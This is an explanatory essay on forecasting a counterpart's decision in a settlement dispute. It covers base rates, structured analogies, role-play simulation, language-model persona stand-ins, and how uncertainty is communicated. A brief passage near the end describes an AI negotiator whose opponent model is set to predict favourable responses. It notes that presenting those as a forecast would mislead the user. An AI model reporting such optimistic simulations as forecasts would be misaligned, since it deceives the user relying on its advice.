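The 40 companies also differed from one another, and the 25% already reflects that variety, so a user's objection that they have nothing to do with this company is not enough to change the forecast. A difference matters only if it makes acceptance more or less likely, and Bayes' rule shows how large that effect would have to be to justify the user's own estimate.

Going from 25% to the user's 80% raises the odds from 1:3 to 4:1, a twelvefold increase. The request for a breakdown accounts for a factor of 1.6, so the remaining evidence would have to be 7.5 times as likely to come from a company about to accept as from one that is not.

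The adviser can ask the user, "Of ten companies that were going to refuse, how many would have looked like this one?" If the user says four, the ratio can't be higher than 2.5, even if every company that was going to accept would have looked like this one. A ratio of 2.5 would raise the forecast from 35% to 57%.

Some facts justify a forecast far from the base rate. If the customer entered bankruptcy yesterday and can't legally pay any creditor, the acceptance rate among solvent companies no longer matters. The adviser should ask for such facts before it gives a number. They are usually easy to recognise because they would almost never occur among customers who accept, or almost never among those who refuse.

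Experts often have weaker grounds for setting a base rate aside. Ruger et al. compared 83 law professors and appellate lawyers with a statistical model for the 2002–03 Supreme Court term. The model used six broad facts about each case, such as the issue area and the type of party, and ignored its specific law and facts. It predicted 75% of the cases correctly, while the experts' individual forecasts were right 59% of the time, even though each expert forecast only cases in their own field. Letting the experts vote on each case raised their accuracy to 66%.

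Specialist knowledge had some value. The experts predicted individual votes about as well as the model did, and they were better at predicting the votes of the more ideologically extreme justices. Later human forecasters, with access to oral argument and commentary, have done much better than 59%. When Stiglitz trained versions of the 2026 model with and without oral argument, the transcripts improved forecasts a great deal for some justices and hardly at all for others.

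Vivid details of a particular case can also mislead. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) describes Chatrie v. United States, a case about police use of phone-location records. After the hearing, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow the practice, which Chatrie had challenged as unconstitutional. The Court later ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search, a result one account called somewhat surprising.

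An AI adviser that departs from the base rate should have evidence that its departures help. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 prediction-market questions, 40% of which resolved "yes". Only Claude Opus 4.5 scored better than a constant forecast of 40%, and its Brier score was just 6% lower.

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), newer models did better on a different subject, forecasting whether late-stage cancer drug trials would be completed. Three of the four models beat the base rate's Brier score of 0.193, with scores between 0.101 and 0.130. The fourth, DeepSeek, scored 0.223. It had answered exactly 0% or 100% for most trials, and its score improved to 0.148 after the researchers rescaled its probabilities.

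Even so, all four were too pessimistic. Their average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%, but 75% of the trials were completed. Neither test involved a counterpart in a dispute, so an adviser would still need to check its own record on questions like the supplier's.

### France's ban on analysing named judges

A user might also ask how the judge in the case usually rules, since that affects what both sides expect from a trial. French law restricts that calculation, in wording that comes from *Amendement no 1425* (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018). The law forbids reusing the identity data of magistrates (judges and prosecutors) or court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

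Terlier and colleagues, members of the National Assembly, wanted to prevent rankings of judges, such as claims that one judge is harsher than another or sides more often with women who bring cases. The ban became Article 33 of the French Parliament's *LOI no 2019-222 du 23 mars 2019* (2019). Stiglitz's model predicts the votes of named justices from their past behaviour, so doing the same for French judges would fall within the ban's wording.

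The ban doesn't affect most base rates. The textbook *Les institutions judiciaires* explains that French law permits algorithmic analysis of court decisions as long as it neither aims to re-identify people nor makes it possible to do so. An adviser could still calculate, for example, how often French courts award the full sum in unpaid-bill cases.

Leaving out the judge might not reduce accuracy much. Lera and colleagues found that judges' records added little in the American cases. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, the blogger pommedeterresautee reports telling a French government inquiry that judges' names did not improve the kind of analysis the blogger's group did. The inquiry also worried that litigants would use judges' records to choose a favourable court.

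Removing the names of lawyers and companies from court decisions could harm a forecast of the counterpart more than removing judges' names. French courts publish magistrates' names by default, but threats against judges on social media have led to calls for hiding them. A working group proposed hiding them in the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025). Its proposal would keep the ban on profiling and also remove lawyers' names, company names and places from the free public database. An adviser relying on that database could then no longer tally a particular company's results in earlier lawsuits or compare courts in one region. Professional users could still get fuller versions under an agreement with the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases.

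## Using analogies without being misled by a vivid one

The supplier, who clearly remembers that the customer "folded in a week" last time, reads through the firm's 40 offers and still thinks the customer will pay. The supplier is using the earlier dispute as an analogy and expects this one to end the same way. Past cases are useful evidence, but people can easily give a memorable one more weight than a whole table of others.

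### Why one story outweighs forty cases

People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Stories are easier to recall than percentages. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) reports an experiment in which people guessed whether a randomly chosen review of an invented product was positive, after seeing either a statistic about many reviews or one review with some descriptive detail. The researchers' summary, republished by the Japanese research institute RIETI, gives results for 984 people. The statistic moved their beliefs by about 20 percentage points at first, and the single review by about 18. A day later, the statistic's effect had shrunk to about 5 points and the review's to about 12. Similarly, a supplier might accept a statistic such as "10 of 40" on Monday but by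 Tuesday remember only the week the customer folded.

A story can keep influencing people even after they learn that it is irrelevant. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) gave 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on invented companies, sometimes with a short story attached. For half the companies, they then revealed that the verdict was about a different company, so beliefs should have returned to where they started. Beliefs stayed about 1 point off after a bare verdict and about 4 points off after one with a story. Even people who knew the story had influenced them did not fully correct for it. The extra effect disappeared when the stories were neutral instead of praising or criticising the company. A 4-point effect can't explain the gap between 25% and the user's 80%, but the adviser still has reason to write "paid within a week" instead of "folded".

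The story also seems relevant because it involves the same company, but a different person may be making the decision, and the sum at stake may differ.

People may also choose an analogy after reaching their conclusion. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, suspect that people without a procedure look for a case that supports their forecast and then stop. They describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. Officials considered Milford Haven, a British oil port, the most comparable site and looked no further. Two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

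### Munich, Vietnam and two tests of an analogy

While deciding whether to intervene massively in Vietnam, President Lyndon Johnson wrote himself a note: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." At Munich in 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain accepted Hitler's demand for part of Czechoslovakia, and war followed within a year. Johnson was forecasting that if the United States gave way in Vietnam, its opponents would move on to Thailand. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) reports that Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly warned Johnson that Vietnam was not another Munich, but Johnson did not listen.

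Politicians also use analogies to win support. *Another Munich crisis?* (The Strategist, 2025), an article from an Australian policy institute, cites a study in which historical analogies shifted public support for a foreign-policy action by about 7 percent. The article argues that people who use analogies have usually made up their minds already. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Khong drew on interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to argue that analogies also shape decisions. In that account, analogies to Munich, the Korean War and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu explain America's choices in Vietnam. An adviser usually can't tell whether a user's analogy produced the forecast or came afterwards, so it should test the analogy either way.

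Another weakness of the Munich analogy, as Khong points out, is that its lesson assumes Hitler would have stopped if Britain had stood firm. Nobody can check this, because Britain made a concession and Munich shows only what followed from that.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed ways to test analogies. In the main one, as Donato describes it in *A Framework for Foresight* (2024), decision-makers list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming before they discuss what to do. They then list how each analogy resembles and differs from the present situation. Ernest May advised further discussion unless they could name at least three similarities and three differences. Another test is to ask what new evidence would change a presumption.

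The adviser asks the supplier to find the file on the earlier dispute and fills in the lists.

| Question | Answer for "folded in a week" |
|---|---|
| Known | In 2023 the customer paid an $18,000 bill in full, six days after a letter threatening to sue |
| Unclear | Whether the customer had disputed the bill or simply overlooked it |
| Presumed | The customer's current managers respond to pressure as their predecessors did |
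| Likenesses | Same company, same supplier, unpaid invoices for goods |
| Differences | A $300,000 offer, a lawsuit already under way, a new finance director, and a board and insurer that must agree |

Some likenesses and differences matter much more than others, so counting them isn't enough. The Strategist explains that anyone who draws an analogy is claiming that the shared features determine the outcome and the differences don't. Someone who compares Ukraine today with Czechoslovakia in 1938, for example, is treating it as unimportant that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons. In the supplier's story, the most important difference is that the previous finance director could approve $18,000 alone, while the $300,000 payment needs three separate approvals.

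The support for these tests comes from case histories. Donato presents the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as the main success. President Kennedy's advisers examined their analogies closely and dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade. They kept the comparison between a surprise American air strike and Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy not to attack. But that comparison was a moral argument about what the United States should do, not a forecast of the Soviet response. One well-handled crisis can't show whether these tests make forecasts more accurate.

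### Structured analogies, step by step

Green and Armstrong tested a more formal procedure, which they call structured analogies. It has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short description of the present conflict and, where possible, lists its possible outcomes. Advice should come from unbiased experts or from experts with opposing biases.
2. The administrator recruits people likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five.
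3. Each expert describes as many past cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert lists likenesses and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes now.
5. The administrator derives a forecast using a rule fixed beforehand. In the test, the forecast was the outcome of the case that the expert rated most similar.

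The rule exists because experts may know useful cases but combine the information badly. In a completed questionnaire about a hostile bid for a telephone company, one expert listed a bank takeover rated 8, a merger of government agencies rated 4 and a merger of facilities rated 3. Each matched a different outcome. The forecast was a purchase at or near the original offer price, because that outcome matched the bank takeover, the highest-rated case.

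Asking for several cases can change an expert's mind. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was helping to design a school curriculum. The team predicted that their proposal would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member to think of similar projects. The colleague recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years, and the team's own project ended up taking eight years.

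### How well structured analogies worked

Green and Armstrong tried the procedure on the eight conflicts described in the first section. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

| Conflict | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Telco Takeover | 0% (8) | 8% (12) |
| Artists Protest | 10% (20) | 27% (11) |
| 55% Pay Plan | 18% (11) | 57% (14) |
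| Personal Grievance | 31% (13) | 36% (14) |
| Zenith Investment | 36% (14) | 38% (8) |
| Distribution Channel | 38% (17) | 50% (12) |
| Water Dispute | 50% (8) | 92% (12) |
| Nurses Dispute | 73% (15) | 57% (14) |
| Average across conflicts | 32% (106) | 46% (97) |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, although most of the average gain came from the pay plan and the water dispute. The researchers used a permutation test to check whether luck could explain the gain. If the method made no difference, each conflict's gap would be equally likely to favour either method. Of the 256 possible combinations of directions, 11 give an average gain at least as large as the real one, a probability of about 0.04. Also counting equally large losses would raise this to about 0.09, so the evidence is encouraging but not strong.

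The comparison was also not randomized. Fewer people responded when asked to use the more demanding method, and those who did may have been more committed. Another 44 forecasts, 34% of them correct, came from experts who were asked for analogies but couldn't think of any. The researchers counted these as unaided judgment. Counting them under structured analogies would lower that method's accuracy to roughly 42%.

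The supplier has offered one analogy. Forecasts from experts who offered a single analogy were right 38% of the time, compared with 56% for experts who offered two or more.

The fixed rule seemed to help. In 22 cases, experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies, and 25% of those forecasts were right. Applying the rule to the same analogies produced forecasts that were right 45% of the time. The choice of rule also mattered, since four alternatives that used all the analogies, for example by adding up similarity ratings, were right only 39% or 40% of the time.

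The published version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), also highlights an accuracy of 60% when experts had thought of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. The working paper shows that this figure is based on 23 forecasts, fewer than three per conflict. Even if all 23 were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 40% to 77%. The other 72 forecasts were right 39% of the time.

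The researchers also divided the forecasts in several other ways, which made it more likely that some group would look good by chance. They had expected direct experience to help, but two other measures of experience were associated with lower accuracy. Experts with at least five years in conflict management were less accurate than newer ones, and so were those who rated themselves highly familiar with similar conflicts. People who had lived through several similar disputes might also have forecast well without the method.

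The 60% accuracy is therefore a reason to look for several first-hand cases, but an adviser shouldn't promise it. An AI adviser has no first-hand experience of disputes, so people such as the supplier's lawyer would have to provide the cases.

### Applying the method to "folded in a week"

Before looking at any outcomes, the adviser decides to use the top-rated case. It then collects cases from the supplier and the law firm.

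| Past case | Similarity | Matching outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Parts maker, $420,000 claim, board and insurer had to agree | 8 | Counter |
| Packaging firm, $600,000 claim, new finance director | 7 | Accept |
| Retailer, $450,000 claim, complaints about faulty goods | 5 | Refuse |
| Furniture maker, $90,000 claim, owner decided alone | 4 | Counter |
| This customer, $18,000 bill in 2023 | 2 | Accept |

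The rule predicts a counter-offer, which the adviser also considers the most likely outcome, at 40%. If the supplier had rated the cases and given its own story a 9, the same rule would have predicted acceptance. Whoever rates the cases should therefore not see how they ended. An AI adviser can remove the outcomes and ask a separate model to rate the cases.

The top four cases come from the firm's 40 offers, so the 25% base rate already includes them and they should not be counted again. The supplier's story is new, and adding it as one more acceptance gives 11 out of 41, or 27%. After the same adjustment for the customer's request for an invoice breakdown, the forecast rises from 35% to 37%. Even that gives the story too much weight, because in 2023 there was no lawsuit or settlement offer.

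### When one precedent deserves more weight

Adding the story to the 40 cases treats this customer like any other company. But a company's own past behaviour may be a better guide than a stranger's. The adviser can allow for this with the same weighting it used for the four offers to companies with a new finance director. If the 25% base rate counts for k cases and the story for one:

estimate = (0.25 × k + 1) / (k + 1)

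The estimate is 27% with k = 40, 40% with k = 4, and about 63% with k = 1. It reaches the user's 80% only if k is about 0.36, which means counting all 40 offers together as roughly a third of one case.

The right value of k depends on how consistently the same party behaves, which the firm's records might show. Suppose ten companies accepted an offer and later received another in a separate lawsuit. If four of them accepted again, the repeat rate is 40%, which corresponds to k = 4. Ten companies is a small sample, but an estimate based on it is better than a guess.

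A precedent deserves the most weight when the same person made the decision under the same constraints. Suppose another supplier sued this customer for $450,000 in October, and the new finance director, who needed approval from the same board and insurer, accepted 60% within three weeks. An estimate of 40% or more would then be reasonable. The 2023 payment involved a different finance director and no outside approval, so it should count about as much as one ordinary case. Munich was an even more distant precedent for Vietnam, because it involved different leaders on another continent almost thirty years earlier.

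The adviser should also ask whether the first decision affects the second. After paying one supplier in October, the customer might have less cash or worry that paying again would invite more lawsuits.

### Precedents can sway an AI adviser too

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, gave models 65 borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims, each with a written policy and three closely similar past cases. When the researchers changed the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate rose by 39 percentage points. Telling it not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect to 29 points. Two of the most capable models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not shift towards the recorded decisions.

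The past cases still influenced the models when the decisions were hidden. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing past cases with strong grounds for approval than after seeing weak ones, by 13 to 41 points. The strong cases apparently made a borderline request look worse. In one example, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek called this a minor inconvenience when the past cases included a rental with no running water.

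These were decisions about rules, not forecasts of a counterpart, but an adviser can use a similar check. It can make the forecast with the supplier's story, without it, and with its ending changed to a refusal. If the story counts as one case among 41, changing the ending should move the forecast by only about three points. A 20-point swing would mean the adviser was giving the story too much weight.

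### Showing the cases that point the other way

The adviser should give the base rate before discussing any story. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training AI forecasters, includes instructions to do this so that a vivid but unrepresentative story doesn't dominate.

The other cases need some detail as well. Graeber and colleagues found that stories lost their advantage in memory when people saw many similar ones, and that people remembered statistics better when they came with context. The adviser could write:

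> Companies accepted 10 of 40 similar offers. In the closest case, a parts maker facing a $420,000 claim replied with a lower figure. A packaging firm with a new finance director accepted, a retailer that had complained about the goods refused, and a furniture maker made a counter-offer. Your customer paid an $18,000 bill within a week in 2023, but one person could approve that payment. Has your customer's new finance director settled any large claims? That could change my forecast.

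One of the four comparison cases ended in acceptance, which matches the base rate of 25% (10 of 40). Showing two acceptances and two failures for balance would suggest a 50% chance. The adviser should choose cases by their similarity to the supplier's, since a dramatic refusal could mislead the supplier as easily as a quick payment. It should also repeat the 10 of 40 figure on the day the lawyer sends the offer, when the supplier may remember the stories better than the count.

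## Simulating the other side

The firm's 40 offers show how often companies accept, but not how this customer's finance director, board and insurer might talk one another into or out of paying $300,000. A simulation is meant to produce that conversation. In *simulated interaction*, people play the parties to a conflict, negotiate and reach a decision, which serves as the forecast. Language models can also play the parties at far lower cost, but researchers know much less about how well the models' decisions match real ones.

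### People playing the parties

To simulate the invented dispute, the law firm might recruit six people with no stake in it. Two play the supplier and its lawyer. The others play the customer's finance director, lawyer, board chair and insurer. Everyone reads the same short description of the lawsuit, plus a page about their own role. The supplier's side offers to settle for $300,000, and the players argue and exchange proposals until the customer's side gives an answer or time runs out. The firm then repeats the exercise with new groups to see whether the first result was typical.

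An easier and more familiar method is to imagine being in the other side's place. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested this on nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, who counted as experts, and 103 second-year undergraduates to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict the decision. The experts were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. When other novices played the roles and interacted, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

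Someone who only imagines the customer's position has to work out every offer and reply alone. In a simulation, the person playing the finance director just needs to answer the current proposal, and the insurer's reply may be one that nobody expected.

Green also compared role-players with specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose. The specialists had done worse in an earlier study, and he wondered whether the choice of conflicts had put them at a disadvantage. He therefore added three conflicts of the kinds game theorists prefer, bringing the total to eight, for *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004).

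| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Students using unaided judgment | 357 | 32% |
| Students in simulated interactions | 105 | 62% |

The 95% interval for the simulations' accuracy is 52% to 71% if all 105 are independent. They may not be, because they cover only eight conflicts and groups that read the same description can make the same mistake. In the earlier study, simulations were right 82% of the time about the nurses' strike but only 29% about the Dutch artists' protest.

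### Who produced the evidence

Those two percentages come from *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002), a review of Green's earlier study. Armstrong thought the design favoured the game theorists because they had volunteered and presumably wanted their method to do well, while many role-players were students in class who might not have taken the exercise seriously. He thought it unlikely that participants had behaved as the researchers expected, but recommended that someone who favoured game theory repeat the study.

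Armstrong recalculated the results without one of the six cases, known as Panalba, because it didn't involve interaction between the parties. Armstrong had already argued that role-playing suits conflicts in which the parties interact. Without Panalba, role-playing was right 61% of the time and game theory 28%. The gap widened because game theorists had done better than role-players on Panalba. The exclusion also means that the 61% is weak evidence of how well role-playing predicts decisions one party makes alone. Green's later set of eight conflicts omits Panalba too.

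Armstrong was too involved with Green's paper to be a detached reviewer. He expected the journal's referees to reject it, so with the editor's permission he told Green that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to their substantive concerns. Most of the evidence for simulated interaction comes from Armstrong and Green, who used overlapping sets of conflicts.

Simulations may also reveal a risk that people overlook. Armstrong describes his earlier study of a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. Unaided judgment gave a 12% chance that the contract would be cancelled, and role-playing gave 42%. Both methods favoured an agreement, but a 42% risk would have justified precautions, and the contract was in fact cancelled.

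### Language models as stand-ins

CIA analysts can talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The agency spent two years developing the tool, according to *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. The CIA's chief technology officer praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had deployed it. The agency did not disclose the underlying technology, as Nover notes in *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* Neither article gives a figure for how often the virtual leaders' answers matched what the real leaders did. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, has since said of new technology, "We simply can’t afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, 2026).

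Published research shows how someone can build such a stand-in. Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, did it for 17 of the 19 members of the committee that sets US interest rates:

1. They collected 24,333 excerpts from the members' speeches, testimony, meeting transcripts and press conferences, and kept only those they could attribute with certainty.
2. They gave a language model a short biography of one member and told it to answer as that person.
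3. For each question, software found the few past statements by that member closest in meaning and added them to the prompt.
4. The prompt also gave current inflation, unemployment and interest rates.
5. The researchers measured how far each answer leaned towards raising or cutting rates, and combined the members into one index.

When each prompt contained only a biography, a classifier could tell which member a stand-in represented 13% of the time, against 6% by chance. Adding three past statements to each prompt raised this to 48%. A forecast based on the index was right for 69% of the committee's decisions from 2022 to 2025, compared with 47% for the base rate. At eight meetings a year, that is about 22 correct out of 32 instead of 15.

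*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated committee members who debate and vote. It reports 93.75% accuracy for the 2023–2024 meetings, which would be 15 out of 16. Tests on past decisions can overstate how well a model forecasts if its training data included the outcomes.

These committee members have spoken in public for years, but the customer's new finance director may have given only two interviews, so a stand-in for that director would mostly reflect the model's general picture of finance directors.

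### Why 88 acceptances out of 100 are not an 88% chance

Suppose the adviser gives a model the facts of the lawsuit, the letters so far and the finance director's few public remarks. It prompts the model 100 times for the director's answer to the $300,000 offer, and 88 of the responses are acceptances. The 95% interval for that share is 80% to 93%.

The interval describes how this model responds to this prompt. Ten thousand runs would narrow it without adding information about the director. Every run starts from the same text, and the answers differ only because the software chooses words partly at random. Users can adjust that randomness, and *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) explains that doing so can substantially change the spread of simulated answers without changing the model. The adviser's real uncertainty is about facts missing from the prompt, such as whether the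 insurer will pay its share.

Models are also poor at producing a requested spread of answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 runs. When they asked it to play survey respondents with given backgrounds, 57% of the combinations of respondent and question produced the same answer in all 50 runs. GPT-4o is an old model, but five other model families also failed to pick numbers evenly. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) pooled the choices of separately simulated characters. In 85% of comparisons, the most common answer took a far larger share than the model's own direct estimate gave it.

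A newer model, GPT-5.4, gave consistent but not especially accurate predictions. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had it play individual chief financial officers (CFOs) and predict each one's stated optimism about the US economy on a scale from 0 to 100. They ran each of 6,075 cases three times. About 96% of the variation in the model's answers was between cases, so the three runs nearly always agreed. But the model's answers explained only 27% of the variation in the real CFOs' answers.

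The design of a simulation can affect the outcome more than the situation it represents. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five AI agents negotiated a regulation over fifteen turns, after which an authority would decide anything unresolved. When the agents kept no structured notes, 314 of 315 negotiations ended without agreement. When they kept short notes on concessions and open issues, most ended in agreement. A user who saw only one version might conclude that a deal was nearly impossible or nearly certain, depending on the version. Because design can matter this much, Green's 62%, which came from people talking to one another, may not apply to models playing the same roles.

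Asking the model directly for the probability is better than pooling simulated respondents. Jang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 survey questions. When they pooled simulated respondents, 46% of the answers would have had to change to match the real survey, compared with 22% when they asked the model once for the whole distribution.

The adviser can also test the simulation on the firm's 40 past offers, with the outcomes removed. Suppose that for 25 of those offers, the simulated company accepts in most runs, but the real companies accepted only 8. A simulated acceptance then corresponds to a 32% chance of a real one, only seven points above the base rate. The simulation's input also includes the customer's request for an invoice breakdown, which the 35% forecast already accounts for, so the adviser leaves that forecast unchanged.

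### Tests on real people's decisions

In the CFO study, the model predicted a CFO's answers better when it had that person's earlier answers. It explained 10% of the variation with no earlier answers and 49% with more than three. In a separate comparison, earlier answers alone explained 31%, while a company profile and web search together explained about 10%. For the supplier, two or three of the finance director's past replies to settlement offers would probably help more than a long company profile. However, the CFOs were reporting opinions, and nobody was bargaining against them.

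More personal data doesn't always make a simulation more accurate. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, simulated people using their answers to more than 500 questions and tested the simulations in 19 new studies. They scored each simulated answer by how close it was to the real person's, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Information given to the model | Average accuracy |
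|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 |
| None about the individual | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 |

Using the full record instead of demographics alone raised the correlation between stand-ins and real people from 0.15 to 0.20, which is still weak. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where a low average error often meant only that the model's answers were close to those typical of people in general.

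Accuracy also depends on the kind of behaviour being predicted. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study in which researchers used interviews to build stand-ins for real people. They divided the stand-ins' accuracy by how consistently the real people repeated their own answers two weeks later. On this measure, the stand-ins scored 0.83 on a social survey but 0.66 on economic games, which are closer to bargaining.

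Public votes allow simulations to be tested against actual decisions. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, simulated 27,770 votes by 710 named members. Their best model scored 0.793 on a 0-to-1 measure that penalises both missed votes and false alarms, compared with 0.666 for always predicting "for". National party was the most useful fact about a member. The model almost never predicted an abstention, although members abstained in about 6% of votes. An adviser's simulation could similarly fail to predict that a customer won't reply.

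Dissenting judges are also hard to predict. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. The models were given a profile of each author's legal philosophy, drawn from earlier opinions, but not the justices' names. Without a profile, a model has to give the same answer for both authors, so it gets exactly half right. With one, the models averaged 62%, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71%. They were right about 83% of the majority authors but only 41% of the dissenters. The profile often failed to change the answer a model would have given without it.

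A simulated finance director could have the same fault. On the supplier's odds, paying $300,000 is cheaper for the customer than going to trial, so a model may accept because that looks sensible. A real director may refuse out of anger or because they don't want to begin a new job by paying a claim. Peng and colleagues list excessive rationality among the ways their stand-ins misrepresented real people. In *Judge AI* (2026), a model that decided the same cases as human judges followed the law more closely than they did, and its decisions resembled those of students.

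### Predicting a bargainer from a few earlier games

An adviser can also forecast the other side's decisions without role-play, by learning from the decisions of many bargainers. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, tried to predict an unfamiliar agent's next move from up to 16 of its earlier games. The agents divided a sum of money or negotiated a price, and sent written messages with their offers. The researchers trained their predictor on 13 agents, each running a different language model, and tested it on 91 agents that students had built for a competition.

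The researchers compared three methods. In direct prompting, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the current game and the agent's earlier ones, then predicted the next move. The second method turned each decision into a row of a table, with the round, the offers so far and a numerical summary of the dialogue. A statistical model learned from the rows for the 13 training agents and for the new agent. The third method added *hidden states*, the internal numbers that a small language model computes as it reads the game. The researchers used only these numbers from the small model, not its prediction.

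The table shows how well each method predicted whether an agent would accept an offer, after 16 earlier games. The score is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Dividing money | Negotiating a price |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.770 | 0.785 |
| Game state and dialogue | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Game state, dialogue and hidden states | 0.831 | 0.852 |

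The trained model's advantage was largest when it had seen none of the agent's earlier games. In that case, direct prompting scored 0.486 in price negotiations, no better than guessing, while the best version with hidden states scored 0.808. Basic facts about the game mattered most, and without them one version's score in price negotiations fell from 0.826 to 0.615. An adviser should therefore record the amount, date and sequence of every offer rather than rely on the tone of the letters.

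All the counterparts were AI agents, and the 91 test agents ran on closely related Gemini models, so the study doesn't show how well the method would predict a human finance director. The score measures only ranking, so a method could put every offer in the right order and still give a 90% chance to offers that agents accept half the time.

Models have also forecast one another's moves in simulated nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found that these forecasts were often accurate but sometimes catastrophically wrong when it mattered most, and that GPT-5.2 systematically underestimated its opponents' aggression.

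Some simulations are designed to favour the user. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an AI negotiator tries several possible moves against a model of its opponent and plays the one that does best. The researchers instruct the opponent model to predict responses that favour the negotiator whenever it is unsure. This encourages the negotiator to explore, which can improve its results over repeated games. The supplier has only one lawsuit, so it would not get that benefit, and an adviser that reported the optimistic responses as a forecast would mislead it.

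### Labelling simulated speech

Simulated speech can be convincing. Helm and Dassori found that a classifier could barely distinguish their stand-ins' statements from real ones. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) reports much the same for simulated posts by members of Congress. Kreutner and colleagues cite research in which people often found imitations of politicians' answers more authentic than the real ones. A supplier who reads "We can live with $300,000" above the finance director's name may remember the director saying it.

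The adviser should therefore avoid quotation marks, the director's real name and the first person when it reports a simulation. It can describe the objections that came up and suggest how to check them. The label belongs in the same paragraph as the simulated material, because users copy passages into emails and leave headings behind. For example:

> In most of 100 runs, an AI model simulating the customer's finance director would not pay until the insurer agreed to contribute. Nobody at the customer has said this, and I have no evidence that the real director takes this view. Your lawyer could ask whether the insurer knows about the offer. My forecast is still 35%, based on the firm's past offers and the customer's request for an invoice breakdown.

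The adviser should leave out the count of 88 acceptances, since the supplier would probably read it as an 88% chance. If the supplier asks for the count, the adviser can give it with the result of the test on past offers, where a simulated acceptance meant a 32% chance of a real one.

Real statements need labels too, with the speaker, date and document, so the supplier can tell them from simulated ones. The adviser should store simulations separately from the case file. Otherwise a later search of the file could return an invented remark as part of the customer's record, and the adviser might use it as evidence in its next forecast.

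## Putting uncertainty into numbers and words

The adviser's 35% is useful only if the supplier understands it as 35%. Many writers would instead say there is "a real possibility" of acceptance. Tetlock's *How much better can we get* gives a range of 22% to 89% for that phrase and 55% to 90% for "probable". A supplier who already believes the chance is 80% could read "a real possibility" as agreement.

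### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that approved the wording. A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65%, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

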